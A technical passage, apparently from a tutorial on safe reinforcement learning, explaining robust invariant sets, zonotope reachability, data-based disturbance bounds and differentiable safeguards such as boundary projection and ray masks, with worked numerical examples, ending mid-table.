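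MuJoCo instead solves an optimisation problem for the contact forces at every time step. According to Suh and colleagues, stiffness is less of a problem in such simulators, and one can differentiate the solution, but jumps caused by geometry remain. Warp prescribes no contact model, so the smoothing depends on the simulator built with it. The reward needs smoothing as well. For the cube task, Xing and colleagues had to replace yes-or-no conditions in the reward with differentiable terms.

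Smoothing contact changes the simulated physics, so a policy can learn to rely on the floor being soft. Suh and colleagues suggest starting with soft contact and making it more realistic as training proceeds. A safety proof can use a different, more accurate model throughout, because it does not depend on how training found the policy's parameters. An inaccurate gradient then reduces the policy's performance but does not invalidate the safety guarantee.

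## Safe action sets and the assumptions behind the proof

To hold for every policy, a safety proof must rely on a restriction on the machine's actions rather than on anything a policy has learned. In each state the machine may execute only actions from a permitted set, and a safeguard replaces any other action the policy proposes. The proof has to show that this restriction keeps the machine safe forever and that the permitted set never becomes empty.

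### The induction proof

Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of actions the machine can physically perform. The *next state set* contains every state that could follow from state $s$ and action $a$ under some permitted disturbance:

$$\mathcal F(s,a)=\{f(s,a,w)\;:\;w\in\mathcal W\}.$$

A *robust control invariant set* $\mathcal C$ is a subset of the safe state set $\mathcal S_s$ in which the machine can always stay:

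$$\forall s\in\mathcal C\;\;\exists a\in\mathcal A:\quad \mathcal F(s,a)\subseteq\mathcal C .$$

The *safe action set* contains all the actions that achieve this:

$$\mathcal A_s(s)=\{a\in\mathcal A\;:\;\mathcal F(s,a)\subseteq\mathcal C\}.$$

Walter and colleagues use the same symbol for both state sets because the safe state set they choose for their balancing tasks is already invariant.

If the machine starts in $\mathcal C$ and executes only safe actions, then $s_t\in\mathcal C$ at every time $t$. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at $t=0$ by assumption. If it holds at time $t$, then $\mathcal A_s(s_t)$ is not empty because $\mathcal C$ is invariant, so the safeguard has a safe action $a_t$ to execute. The next state is in $\mathcal F(s_t,a_t)$ regardless of the gust, and this set lies inside $\mathcal C$ by the definition of a safe action, so the claim also holds at $t+1$. Every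 state in $\mathcal C$ satisfies the specifications, so the machine never violates them.

This argument does not involve the policy, the reward or the training algorithm. The controller chooses each action before it knows the gust, but it sees the resulting state before choosing the next action. Invariance therefore requires only that each state in the set has an action that keeps the next state in the set whatever the gust. Requiring one fixed sequence of actions to work against every sequence of gusts would be much stricter, and often no such sequence exists.

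### Constraint sets that are not invariant

A vehicle drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The only specification is that it must not touch the wall. Its braking distance is $v^2/(2b)=0.5$ metres, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the deceleration, so at 0.4 metres from the wall it still satisfies the specification but can no longer avoid a crash. The constraint set includes such states, and an invariant set must exclude them by requiring a distance of at least $v^2/(2b)$. At 0.3 metres, the vehicle may drive no faster than about 0.77 m/s. For the quadrotor, tilt matters as well as speed, because it must first lean away from the wall before it can slow down.

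An example with one state variable shows all three sets in numbers. Let

$$x'=x+a+w,\qquad |w|\le0.1,\quad |a|\le0.5,$$

and call a state safe if $|x|\le1$. The next state set is the interval from $x+a-0.1$ to $x+a+0.1$, which fits into $[-1,1]$ exactly when $|x+a|\le0.9$. At $x=0.8$ this allows actions from $-1.7$ to $0.1$, and the actuator limit reduces the range to $[-0.5,\,0.1]$. At the edge, $x=1$, the safe actions are $[-0.5,\,-0.1]$. Every state in $[-1,1]$ has at least one safe action, so here the constraint set is invariant.

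If the actuator is limited to $|a|\le0.05$, the controller cannot produce the action of $-0.1$ or less that it needs at $x=1$, so the set is not invariant. The standard repair is to delete every state without a safe action and check again, because the deletion may leave other states without one. Here each pass removes 0.05 from both ends until nothing remains. A steady disturbance of 0.1 exceeds the largest available action, so it eventually drives $x$ out of the set from any starting point. No safeguard can prevent this without a stronger actuator, smaller disturbances or a weaker specification.

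### Finding an invariant set

When a system has few state variables, a program can carry out this search on a grid. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) divides the permitted states into cells and represents the dynamics as a directed graph. It uses the graph to compute an inner and an outer approximation of the largest robust control invariant set, and proves that the method converges to that set. A safeguard needs the inner approximation, while the outer one indicates how much the inner one may be missing. The number of cells limits the method. At a hundred cells per variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 cells and the flat quadrotor, which has six variables, needs a trillion. The paper leaves systems with more variables to future work.

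Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, report the same exponential growth for Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the usual approach for general nonlinear systems. They therefore use a smaller set with a simple shape. They fix a linear controller that steers the system towards a resting point, then compute a convex set around that point that the system does not leave under this controller. Walter and colleagues chose invariant sets over control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach the boundary of the safe set, because suitable barrier functions are hard to find for complex systems. They compute the invariant sets for their pendulum and quadrotor with a zonotope method by Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff.

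Bastani's backup check avoids computing a large set in advance. Its precomputed set can contain only safe resting positions, and a state counts as recoverable if the backup controller safely reaches one of them within $N$ steps. The recoverable states replace $\mathcal C$ in the induction, because a known series of backup actions leads from each of them to rest. The computing time per action grows in proportion to $N$, and if the check runs out of time, the program can safely treat it as failed. The basic version would fail after a tiny push at an unstable resting point, such as a pole balanced upright, so Bastani adds a feedback controller there.

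### Reachability analysis with zonotopes

*Reachability analysis* computes the next state set or, where exact computation is impossible, a larger set that encloses it. An enclosure suffices for the proof because if it lies in $\mathcal C$, so does the true next state set.

Walter and colleagues represent these sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are its *generators*:

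$$\langle c,G\rangle=\{\,c+G\beta\;:\;|\beta_i|\le1\text{ for all }i\,\}.$$

To reach any of its points, start at the centre and move along each generator by a factor between $-1$ and $1$. Two perpendicular generators in the plane make a rectangle, and a third one along the diagonal turns it into a hexagon. Two operations that reachability analysis uses constantly are cheap in this form:

$$\langle c_1,G_1\rangle\oplus\langle c_2,G_2\rangle=\langle c_1+c_2,\,[G_1\;\,G_2]\rangle,\qquad M\langle c,G\rangle=\langle Mc,\,MG\rangle .$$

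The first operation, the *Minkowski sum*, adds every point in one set to every point in another, and is used to add a disturbance to a set of states. The second applies a linear map. Describing a zonotope by its faces instead of its centre and generators would take far more numbers. A zonotope with $\eta$ generators in $n$ dimensions can have up to $2\binom{\eta}{n-1}$ faces (Lützow and Althoff, 2024, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*). For 20 generators in the quadrotor's six dimensions, that is up to 31,008 faces, while the centre and generators take 126 numbers.

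To check whether a point $p$ lies in a zonotope, a program looks for factors $\gamma$ with $p=c+G\gamma$ and $|\gamma_i|\le1$. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear objective and constraints, which solvers handle quickly. Checking exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Walter and colleagues use a condition that is sufficient but not necessary: $\langle c_1,G_1\rangle\subseteq\langle c_2,G_2\rangle$ if there are a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\gamma$ with

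$$G_1=G_2\Gamma,\qquad c_2-c_1=G_2\gamma,\qquad \big\|[\Gamma\;\,\gamma]\big\|_\infty\le1,$$

where the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The condition works because every point $c_1+G_1\beta$ of the first zonotope equals $c_2+G_2(\Gamma\beta-\gamma)$, and the row sums keep each entry of $\Gamma\beta-\gamma$ between $-1$ and $1$. In the scalar example at $x=0.8$, it reads $0.1+|0.8+a|\le1$, which gives the same safe actions as before. In higher dimensions the test sometimes fails although containment holds. The safeguard then forbids an action that was in fact safe, but it never permits an unsafe one.

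### Linearisation and convexity

For general dynamics, the next state depends on the action in a nonlinear way. Walter and colleagues enclose it at the current state by a linear function of the action plus a *noise zonotope*:

$$\mathcal F(s,a)\subseteq Ma\oplus\langle c+c_{\mathcal W},\,G_{\mathcal W}\rangle .$$

Here $M$ is the Jacobian with respect to the action, $c$ is a constant offset, and the noise zonotope $\langle c_{\mathcal W},G_{\mathcal W}\rangle$ must cover both the disturbance and the linearisation error. For the flat quadrotor, the sine and cosine in the equations depend only on the current tilt, so one Euler step is exactly linear in the action and there is no linearisation error. In the scalar example, replacing $a$ by $\sin a$ would introduce an error of at most about 0.021 for $|a|\le0.5$, so the noise bound would grow from 0.1 to 0.121. The largest safe outward action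 at $x=0.8$ would then shrink from 0.1 to 0.079, although 0.1 would still be safe in the true system.

With this enclosure the safe action set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. Walter and colleagues prove this by writing the permitted positions of the noise zonotope as a Minkowski difference, an operation that preserves convexity. It can also be proved directly. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be safe actions and $z$ any point of the offset noise zonotope, so that $Ma_1+z$ and $Ma_2+z$ both lie in $\mathcal C$. If $\mathcal C$ is convex, it also contains $M(\lambda a_1+(1-\lambda)a_2)+z$ for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, because this point lies on the line segment between the other two. This holds for every $z$, so the mixed action is safe.

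The proof assumes that $\mathcal C$ is convex and that the next state is linear in the action. A pillar in the room can break the first condition, because the quadrotor may be able to fly safely past it on either side while the average of the two commands leads into it. To keep $\mathcal C$ convex, a designer has to restrict the quadrotor to a convex region beside the pillar, which gives up some of the free space. In return, finding the safe action nearest to a proposed one becomes a convex problem with a single solution.

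### What a conservative enclosure costs

An enclosure that is too large rules out safe actions, though it does not invalidate the proof. If the designer of the scalar system assumes disturbances of up to 0.4 when the real ones stay below 0.1, the safe actions at $x=0.8$ shrink to $[-0.5,\,-0.2]$. The controller then has to push the state inwards even when it is in no danger of leaving the safe set. If the assumed bound exceeds 0.5, no invariant set exists and the designer cannot prove safety, although the real system is easy to keep safe.

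Errors also accumulate when a program computes sets over many steps. Bastani points out that for nonlinear dynamics they compound quickly and can make verification fail even when the system is safe. A safeguard that checks one step at a time accumulates less error because it starts each check from the newly measured state, whereas the computation of the invariant set usually can't restart from measurements. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so one centred on a hover point a metre from the wall can extend at most a metre in the opposite direction, even if the room is ten metres wide. Walter and colleagues list this symmetry as a limitation of their method and note that computing tight enclosures for complex systems is still an active field of research.

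### Assumptions about the real machine

The induction is valid mathematics, but it protects a real machine only if several assumptions hold.

The most obvious assumption is that $\mathcal W$ covers the real disturbances. Suppose the disturbance in the scalar example can actually reach 0.15. At $x=0.8$ the safeguard permits $a=0.1$, so the next state can be 1.05, outside the safe set. The controller could bring this system back in the next step, but it could not undo a quadrotor's collision with a wall. Had the designer assumed 0.15 from the start, the set would still have been invariant, with the largest outward action at $x=0.8$ reduced to 0.05. In the experiments of Walter and colleagues, the bound on each acceleration disturbance of the quadrotor is 0.1, about 1% of gravity, which a real gust could plausibly exceed. For a heated house, they took the range of outdoor temperatures from recorded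 data, apparently about −10 to 32 degrees Celsius, so the proof would not cover a hotter day.

The proof also assumes that the controller knows the current state. If a sensor shows 0.8 when the true value is 0.85, the permitted action 0.1 can again lead to 1.05. A designer who knows that the sensor error never exceeds 0.05 can treat the state as an interval and add the error to the disturbance, which reduces the largest outward action at a reading of 0.8 to 0.05. In more complex machines, some state variables have no sensor, and Lützow and Althoff note that estimating them with guaranteed bounds adds uncertainty.

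Actions must take effect at the modelled time. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) uses a brake test bench as its case study, where the hydraulic unit responded to a command only after 0.14 seconds. With this delay, the vehicle in front of the wall would travel another 0.14 metres before slowing down and would need 0.64 metres to stop instead of 0.5. The state in a correct model must include commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect.

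The induction proves safety only at the sampling times. Under constant acceleration $u$, a quadrotor's path can deviate from the straight line between two sampled positions by up to $u\,\Delta t^2/8$. At 10 m/s², this is about 3 millimetres for a step of 0.05 seconds and 31 centimetres for a step of half a second. An explicit Euler step also misplaces the end position by $u\,\Delta t^2/2$, or about 1.3 centimetres for the shorter step. Walter and colleagues simulate with Euler-type steps and use these to define their transition function, so their guarantee applies to the discretised system. To extend it to a physical machine, a designer would have to add the discretisation error to the noise zonotope and compute reachable sets that cover the whole interval between steps.

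Numerical solvers satisfy constraints only up to a tolerance. If a solver returns 0.100001 where the limit is 0.1, the worst disturbance takes $x$ from 0.8 to 1.000001. The excess is physically harmless, but the state is outside $\mathcal C$, where the proof doesn't guarantee a safe action, and the next optimisation problem may have no solution. Shrinking the sets by slightly more than the tolerance prevents this if the smaller set is still invariant. The software also needs a backup safe action in case the solver fails or takes too long.

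### Fitting the disturbance set to recorded data

*Reachset-conformant identification* can determine the size of $\mathcal W$ from measurements. A model is *reachset-conformant* to a real system if, for every starting state, input sequence and time step, the model's set of possible outputs includes every output the real system can produce. If the outputs are the full state, this implies the single-step enclosure that the induction needs.

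In practice one records a number of test cases, each a run of the machine with known inputs, and looks for the smallest disturbance set that explains them all. The designer first chooses a model and the directions $g_i$ in which the disturbance may act. The set is then a zonotope with adjustable widths $\alpha_i\ge0$:

$$\mathcal W=\Big\{\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i g_i\;:\;|\lambda_i|\le1\Big\}.$$

The optimisation minimises the total size of the predicted sets while requiring every recorded measurement to lie in the set predicted for its time step. Replacing the product $\alpha_i\lambda_i$ with a single variable $\beta_i$, where $|\beta_i|\le\alpha_i$, makes all constraints linear. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) formulated the problem for linear systems with linear costs and constraints, and Lützow and Althoff extended the approach to nonlinear models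 and to models learned entirely from data. In the scalar example, if the recorded values of $x'-x-a$ range from −0.07 to 0.09, the smallest interval centred on zero that contains them has a half-width of 0.09.

Lützow and Althoff require the later safety check to use the same reachability algorithm that was used to identify the disturbance set, or a more conservative one. Some algorithms compute larger reachable sets than others, and with such an algorithm, a disturbance set that is too small can still appear to explain the data.

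The larger limitation is that the data are finite. Lützow and Althoff say plainly that one can check conformance for the recorded samples but cannot prove it in general. In the scalar example, nothing rules out a disturbance of 0.12 on the next day. Lützow and colleagues give a statistical guarantee instead. If the identification fits $n_{\text{params}}$ parameters to $n_m$ test cases, the probability that a new test case stays inside the predicted sets throughout is, on average over the possible data,

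$$\mathbb E[\text{coverage}]\;\ge\;1-\frac{n_{\text{params}}}{n_m+1}.$$

The brake experiment shows how much data this requires. Lützow and colleagues fitted a set with six widths to six braking runs on dry, wet and corroded discs. The predicted sets also enclosed two held-out runs. Yet even if only the six widths count as parameters, the formula guarantees a coverage of just one seventh, and reaching 99% would take 599 runs. They state that their eight test cases are too few for practically useful guarantees. The safety proof no longer covers a run that leaves the predicted sets, although such a run does not necessarily end in an accident.

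The formula also requires the new test case to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and could equally well have been among them. All the brake runs used the same target pressure, so the guarantee would not extend to other pressures. This condition is hard to meet in reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the policy's actions to increase reward, which may well lead to situations that the recordings hardly cover. Test runs with widely varied inputs reduce the problem, as does further data from the trained policy.

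The guarantee also no longer holds if the machine changes. When the researchers doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the pressure rose faster and fell outside the old predicted sets for part of a new run. After they updated the disturbance set with this run, the model enclosed the run again, but one run is too little data for a useful statistical guarantee. Lützow and colleagues recommend enlarging the disturbance set by a margin based on engineering judgement until enough new data are available.

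Data can justify the bound that the proof assumes, but only with a certain probability. The full safety argument therefore combines a proof that the machine is safe if the disturbance stays in $\mathcal W$ with statistical evidence that the disturbance usually stays there.

### Gaussian processes and probabilistic guarantees

Goodall and Belardinelli model unknown system dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted to observed transitions, it predicts the next state for any state and action as a normal distribution, which is narrow near the observed data and wide far from them. Their shield predicts the result of the policy's proposed action and of up to $N$ backup actions after it. It permits the proposed action if the predicted states stay safe and reach a known invariant set with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup controller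 acts.

If the allowed failure probabilities $\epsilon_t$ add up to $\epsilon$, the whole run stays safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If a total failure probability of 1% is split evenly over 1,000 steps, each step is allowed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Confirming a probability this small by simulation would take about 300,000 failure-free samples for every action, which is why Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the uncertainty with formulas.

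For an unlimited run, the permitted probability of a violation at each step must shrink over time. With a schedule that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest, the permitted probability at the thousandth step is only about one in a billion. Under a normal distribution, the safety margin must then be about 6.1 standard deviations wide, compared with 4.4 for one in 100,000. The result therefore depends on the extreme tails of the predicted distribution. After the first step, however, the true prediction is no longer exactly normal. The method approximates it by a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and such an approximation is least reliable in the tails.

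The method doesn't need complete knowledge of the dynamics, and its uncertainty about them can shrink as the agent gathers data. But it still assumes a known bound on the disturbance, a backup controller and an invariant set for that controller. The invariant set is hard to reconcile with the model's normally distributed sensor noise. Because this noise is unbounded, a linear controller reacting to a large enough measurement error can push the system out of any bounded set, unless its output is limited.

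Both approaches to learning from data guarantee safety only with some probability. In the Gaussian process method, the designer sets an acceptable probability of failure for each step. With a conformant model, safety is guaranteed as long as the disturbance stays in $\mathcal W$, and the uncertainty is about whether $\mathcal W$ is large enough.

### One model for the gradient and another for the proof

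The induction proof uses the invariant set, the safeguard and the enclosure of $\mathcal F$, whereas the analytic gradient only changes the parameters $\theta$. Since the safeguard is valid for any proposed action, it is valid for every $\theta$ that training could produce. Inaccuracies in the simulator, such as softened contact, therefore do not affect the proof.

Suppose the reward in the scalar example is $-x^2$, and a programming error in the simulator reverses the effect of the action, so that the gradient comes from $x'=x-a$. At $x=0.8$ the policy learns to propose 0.5, the strongest outward push. The safeguard uses the correct model and reduces the action to 0.1. From then on the system stays between 0.8 and 1, inside the safe set, but its reward is at most −0.64 per step. A well-trained policy would keep $x$ within 0.1 of zero, for a reward of at least −0.01 per step.

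If the simulator is correct but the safeguard contains the reversed sign, the safeguard would classify actions from −0.1 to 0.5 as safe at $x=0.8$. If the policy then proposed 0.5 while exploring, the safeguard would allow it, and the next state would lie between 1.2 and 1.4. This error in the safety model can cause a crash, whereas the same error in the gradient model reduces performance.

Designers can use this freedom to give each model the properties it needs. The gradient model should be smooth and fast and represent typical behaviour well. The safety model can be crude as long as it encloses the system's true behaviour, including the worst case. Walter and colleagues already work this way to some extent. Their simulator advances the nonlinear equations with one sampled disturbance at a time, whereas the safeguard checks a linear enclosure that covers all disturbances. In one variant,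 they also replace the safeguard's derivative with a simpler one. The resulting gradient can be wrong when the best action is unsafe, and it can stall learning, but the executed actions remain safe.

The separation between training and the safety proof has limits. If the training model and the safety model both take the quadrotor's mass from the same faulty data sheet, the error also affects the proof, so the safety model needs its own validation. A diverging gradient can make the network output NaN (not a number), which the program has to replace with an admissible action before applying the safeguard. If training also adjusts the safeguard's parameters, as in some methods based on control barrier functions, the gradient does reach the safety mechanism, and the designer has to prove that the safeguard stays valid for every parameter value that training could produce.

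## Passing gradients through a safeguard

The safety proof does not need the safeguard's derivative, but training with analytic gradients does. The safeguard $g$ turns the proposed action $a_t$ into the executed action $a_{s,t}=g(s_t,a_t)$, and the gradient formula for backpropagation through time gains one factor:

$$\nabla_\theta R=\sum_t\Big(\gamma^t\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_{s,t}}+\lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{s,t}}\Big)\,\frac{\partial a_{s,t}}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(s_t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

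The bracket measures how the return would change if the executed action changed slightly. Multiplying by the safeguard's Jacobian $\partial a_s/\partial a$ gives the effect of a slight change in the proposed action. If the Jacobian is the identity matrix, the gradient passes through unchanged. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing from its action at that step, however much a different action would have increased the return.

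The safeguard also affects how one state influences the next, because the safe action set depends on the state. In the earlier scalar system $x'=x+a+w$, the largest safe action near $x=0.8$ is $0.9-x$. If the policy proposes 0.3, a safeguard that picks the nearest safe action executes $0.9-x$, and the next state is $x+(0.9-x)+w=0.9+w$. The next state doesn't depend on $x$, so rewards after this step contribute no gradient to earlier actions.

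### Five requirements

Walter and colleagues ask five things of a safeguard for this kind of training. The first two are necessary and the others desirable:

1. It maps every feasible action to a safe one.
2. It has at least a generalised derivative everywhere, which rules out jumps.
3. It is continuously differentiable and its Jacobian has full rank, so no direction of the gradient disappears.
4. It intervenes rarely.
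5. It computes quickly.

Clarke's generalised derivative covers kinks, where the ordinary derivative does not exist. For example, the function min(x, 1) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 0 above it, so its Clarke derivative at the kink is the set of all values from 0 to 1. For a function with several inputs, the set contains the limits of the Jacobians at smooth points approaching the kink, and all weighted averages of those limits. A training program may use any element of the set, and the choice hardly matters because random proposals almost never fall exactly on a kink.

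No safeguard can meet the first, third and fourth requirements in full. If a safeguard leaves every safe action unchanged and is continuously differentiable, its slope just inside the safe boundary is 1. By continuity, its slope at the boundary is also 1. The safeguard would then map a proposal slightly outside the boundary to an action that is also slightly outside, and so unsafe. A designer must therefore accept either a loss of gradient for unsafe proposals or some distortion of safe ones.

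### Boundary projection

Take a machine with two action components that can each range from −2 to 2, and suppose that the safe action set in the current state is the box $[-1,1]^2$. The policy proposes $a=(1.5,\,0.3)$. *Boundary projection* replaces it with the nearest safe action:

$$g(a)=\arg\min_{a_s\in\mathcal A_s}\lVert a_s-a\rVert^2 .$$

For a box this means clipping each component, so the machine executes $(1,\,0.3)$. A small change in the first component of the proposal has no effect on the result, while a small change in the second passes through fully. The Jacobian is

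$$\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now suppose the gradient of the return with respect to the executed action is $(-1,\,0)$, so lowering the action's first component would raise the return. Multiplying this gradient by the Jacobian gives $(0,\,0)$. The better action lies inside the safe set, but the policy receives no signal to move towards it and keeps proposing 1.5.

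The zero gradient is correct, because proposals of 1.5 and 1.49 lead to the same executed action and the same return. Exploration noise helps if it sometimes moves the proposal back into the safe set. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 0.6% of proposals have a first component below 1. About two-thirds of 64-proposal batches contain none of these, so their gradient in that direction is exactly zero. Suh and colleagues described the same empirical bias for steep ramps, but here a plateau causes it.

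### Differentiating through an optimisation problem

Clipping works only for boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. For other sets, the safeguard has to run a solver, and passing gradients through it requires the derivative of the solver's answer. Recording every iteration of the solver and backpropagating through all of them gives this derivative, but takes memory and time. *Implicit differentiation* instead computes it from the final answer alone, using the known equations that the answer has to satisfy.

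Projection onto a set with flat faces is a *quadratic program*, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_z\;\tfrac12z^\top Qz+q^\top z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Kz\le h,\;\;Ez=b .$$

At the solution, the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* hold. Besides the constraints themselves, they require multipliers $\kappa\ge0$ and $\nu$ with

$$Qz+q+K^\top\kappa+E^\top\nu=0,\qquad \kappa_i\,(K_iz-h_i)=0\;\text{ for all }i .$$

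The multiplier $\kappa_i$ measures how hard constraint $i$ pushes on the solution. The second condition, *complementary slackness*, means that a constraint can push only if the solution touches it. The proposed action enters through $q$ alone. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system for the change $dz$ in the solution:

$$\begin{pmatrix}Q&K^\top&E^\top\\ D(\kappa)K&D(Kz-h)&0\\E&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dz\\d\kappa\\d\nu\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-dq\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

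where $D(\cdot)$ places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. If the limits $h$ vary with the state, further terms appear on the right and supply the derivative of the safe action with respect to the state.

In the example, only the constraint $z_1\le1$ is active. The first component satisfies $z_1-1.5+\kappa=0$ with $z_1=1$, so $\kappa=0.5$. The system for this component is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dz_1\\d\kappa\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}da_1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

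The second row forces $dz_1=0$, and the first then gives $d\kappa=da_1$. Raising the proposal therefore increases $\kappa$, the pressure against the constraint, but leaves $z_1$ unchanged. For a safe proposal with $a_1=0.8$, the second row becomes $-0.2\,d\kappa=0$, so $d\kappa=0$ and $dz_1=da_1$. At exactly $a_1=1$, the proposal lies on the constraint boundary and $\kappa=0$, so the second row is zero and the system has no unique solution. The safeguard has a kink at this point, where only the generalised derivative exists.

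Amos and Kolter used this system in *OptNet* (2017) to place a quadratic program inside a neural network as a layer. The library CVXPYLayers (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) makes the approach convenient for a wider class of convex problems. The programmer writes the problem in the modelling language CVXPY, and the library returns the solution and its derivatives. Walter and colleagues use CVXPYLayers for their safeguards.

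The optimization problem can have many more variables than the action has components. If an action is safe only when the set of possible next states fits into an invariant set, the variables also include the matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $\gamma$ from the zonotope containment test. With 20 generators for the invariant set and two for the disturbance, these add 60 unknowns to the two action components.

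### The rank of the projection's Jacobian

The loss of gradient affects every zonotope, whatever its shape. Walter and colleagues prove that if the safe action set is a zonotope in $d$ dimensions and the projection is differentiable at $a$, then

$$\operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}=d\;\text{ if }a\in\mathcal A_s,\qquad \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}\le d-1\;\text{ otherwise.}$$

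The theorem assumes *strict complementarity*, meaning that every constraint the solution touches has a positive multiplier. This excludes the kinks.

The proof solves the differentiated KKT system. When the safe action is written as $c+G\beta$, some of the factors $\beta_i$ sit at their limits of −1 or 1 and cannot respond to a small change in the proposal. Let $G_F$ contain the generators whose factors are still free to move. The Jacobian is then

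$$\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}=G_F\,(G_F^\top G_F)^{\dagger}\,G_F^\top ,$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. This matrix projects any vector onto the directions that the free generators span. At the nearest safe point, the remaining error $a-a_s$ must be perpendicular to all of these directions, since otherwise moving along one of them would reduce the distance. For an unsafe proposal the error is not zero, so the free generators cannot span the whole space, and at least one direction is missing. In the example, the generators are the two coordinate directions, the first factor is at its limit, and the error $(0.5,\,0)$ is perpendicular to the free direction $(0,\,1)$.

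The gradient can lose more than one direction. The safeguard maps a proposal of $(1.5,\,1.2)$ to the corner $(1,\,1)$, where both factors are at their limits and the Jacobian is zero. If an untrained policy spread its proposals evenly over the feasible box, a quarter of them would be safe, half would lose one direction of the gradient and a quarter would lose both. If the action has only one component, as in a pendulum driven by one torque, every unsafe proposal loses its whole gradient.

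### A penalty on the correction

The usual repair adds a penalty for the distance between the proposed and the safe action to the policy's loss, as Chen, Donti and colleagues proposed in 2021:

$$c\,\lVert a_s-a\rVert^2,\qquad\text{with gradient}\quad 2c\,(a_s-a)^\top\Big(\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}-I\Big).$$

With $c=0.1$, the gradient in the example is $0.2\times(-0.5,\,0)$ times the matrix with diagonal $(-1,\,0)$, which equals $(0.1,\,0)$. Training moves against the gradient of a loss, so the penalty lowers the first component of the proposal, the direction that the projection had removed from the gradient.

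The penalty can be slow to correct an unsafe proposal. If each update changed the action directly by 0.1 times the gradient, the excess over the boundary would shrink by 2% per update, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0.05 would take about 114 updates. A larger $c$ speeds this up, but Walter and colleagues advise keeping the penalty small relative to the original loss. The penalty alone brings the proposal only up to the boundary, where exploration noise makes about half the proposals safe. The reward's own gradient passes through these safe proposals.

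For a policy without noise, the penalty does not change which executed actions are best, because the policy can propose the best safe action itself, and the penalty is then zero.

### Ray masks

A *ray mask* keeps the gradient by compressing the entire feasible set into the safe set. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues introduced the linear version in 2024. Let $\bar a$ be the centre of the safe action set and $d_a$ the unit vector from $\bar a$ towards the proposal. Along this ray, let $\ell_a$ be the distance to the proposal, $\ell_s$ the distance to the safe boundary and $\ell_f$ the distance to the feasible boundary. The mask is

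$$g(a)=\bar a+\omega\,\ell_s\,d_a,\qquad \omega_{\text{lin}}=\frac{\ell_a}{\ell_f}.$$

Since $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, the result lies between the centre and the safe boundary. The mask therefore works with any safe set that contains the line segment from the centre to each point in the set, as every convex set does.

In the example, the ray from the origin through $(1.5,\,0.3)$ leaves the safe box at $(1,\,0.2)$ and the feasible box at $(2,\,0.4)$. The proposed action lies three quarters of the way to the feasible boundary, so the machine executes three quarters of $(1,\,0.2)$, or $(0.75,\,0.15)$. Both boxes have the same shape, so the mask halves every action and its Jacobian is $\tfrac12I$. The gradient $(-1,\,0)$ becomes $(-0.5,\,0)$, which is weaker but still points in the right direction.

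The mask also alters actions that were already safe, turning $(0.8,\,0)$ into $(0.4,\,0)$, for example. The policy can still reach every safe action, and would propose $(1.6,\,0)$ to obtain $(0.8,\,0)$. But it has to learn to compensate in this way, and the right proposal changes from state to state as the safe set grows and shrinks. The mask also reduces exploration, since a standard deviation of 0.2 in the proposed action becomes 0.1 in the executed action.

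Walter and colleagues prove that for a convex safe set, the Jacobian of every ray mask with a strictly increasing $\omega$ has full rank wherever the mask is differentiable. The theorem leaves out a tiny ball around the centre, where the program returns the centre itself to avoid dividing by zero. The proof describes actions by their distance from the centre and their angles. In these coordinates the mask changes the distance and keeps the angles, so its Jacobian is triangular:

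$$\begin{pmatrix}\ell_s\,\partial\omega/\partial\ell_a&*\\0&I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The asterisk stands for the effect of the angles on the distance. All diagonal entries are positive, so the matrix is invertible. The conversions to and from these coordinates are also invertible away from the centre, so the product of these matrices is invertible.

The published proof includes the stronger conclusion that the mask scales the gradient only along the ray. This is true of angles but not of the action components. When an action moves closer to the centre, a given change of angle shifts it sideways by a smaller distance. In the example, the Jacobian $\tfrac12I$ halves the sideways component too. The error does not affect the theorem about the rank.

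To disturb safe actions less, Walter and colleagues propose a *hyperbolic* ray mask:

$$\omega_{\tanh}=\frac{\tanh(\ell_a/\ell_s)}{\tanh(\ell_f/\ell_s)} .$$

The hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off for large ones, so actions near the centre move little and unsafe actions end up close to the boundary. The proposal $(1.5,\,0.3)$ becomes about $(0.94,\,0.19)$, and the safe action $(0.8,\,0)$ becomes about $(0.69,\,0)$. The table compares the safeguards on the same example.

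| Safeguard | Result for (1.5, 0.3) | Gradient reaching the policy from (−1, 0) | Result for (0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary projection | (1, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
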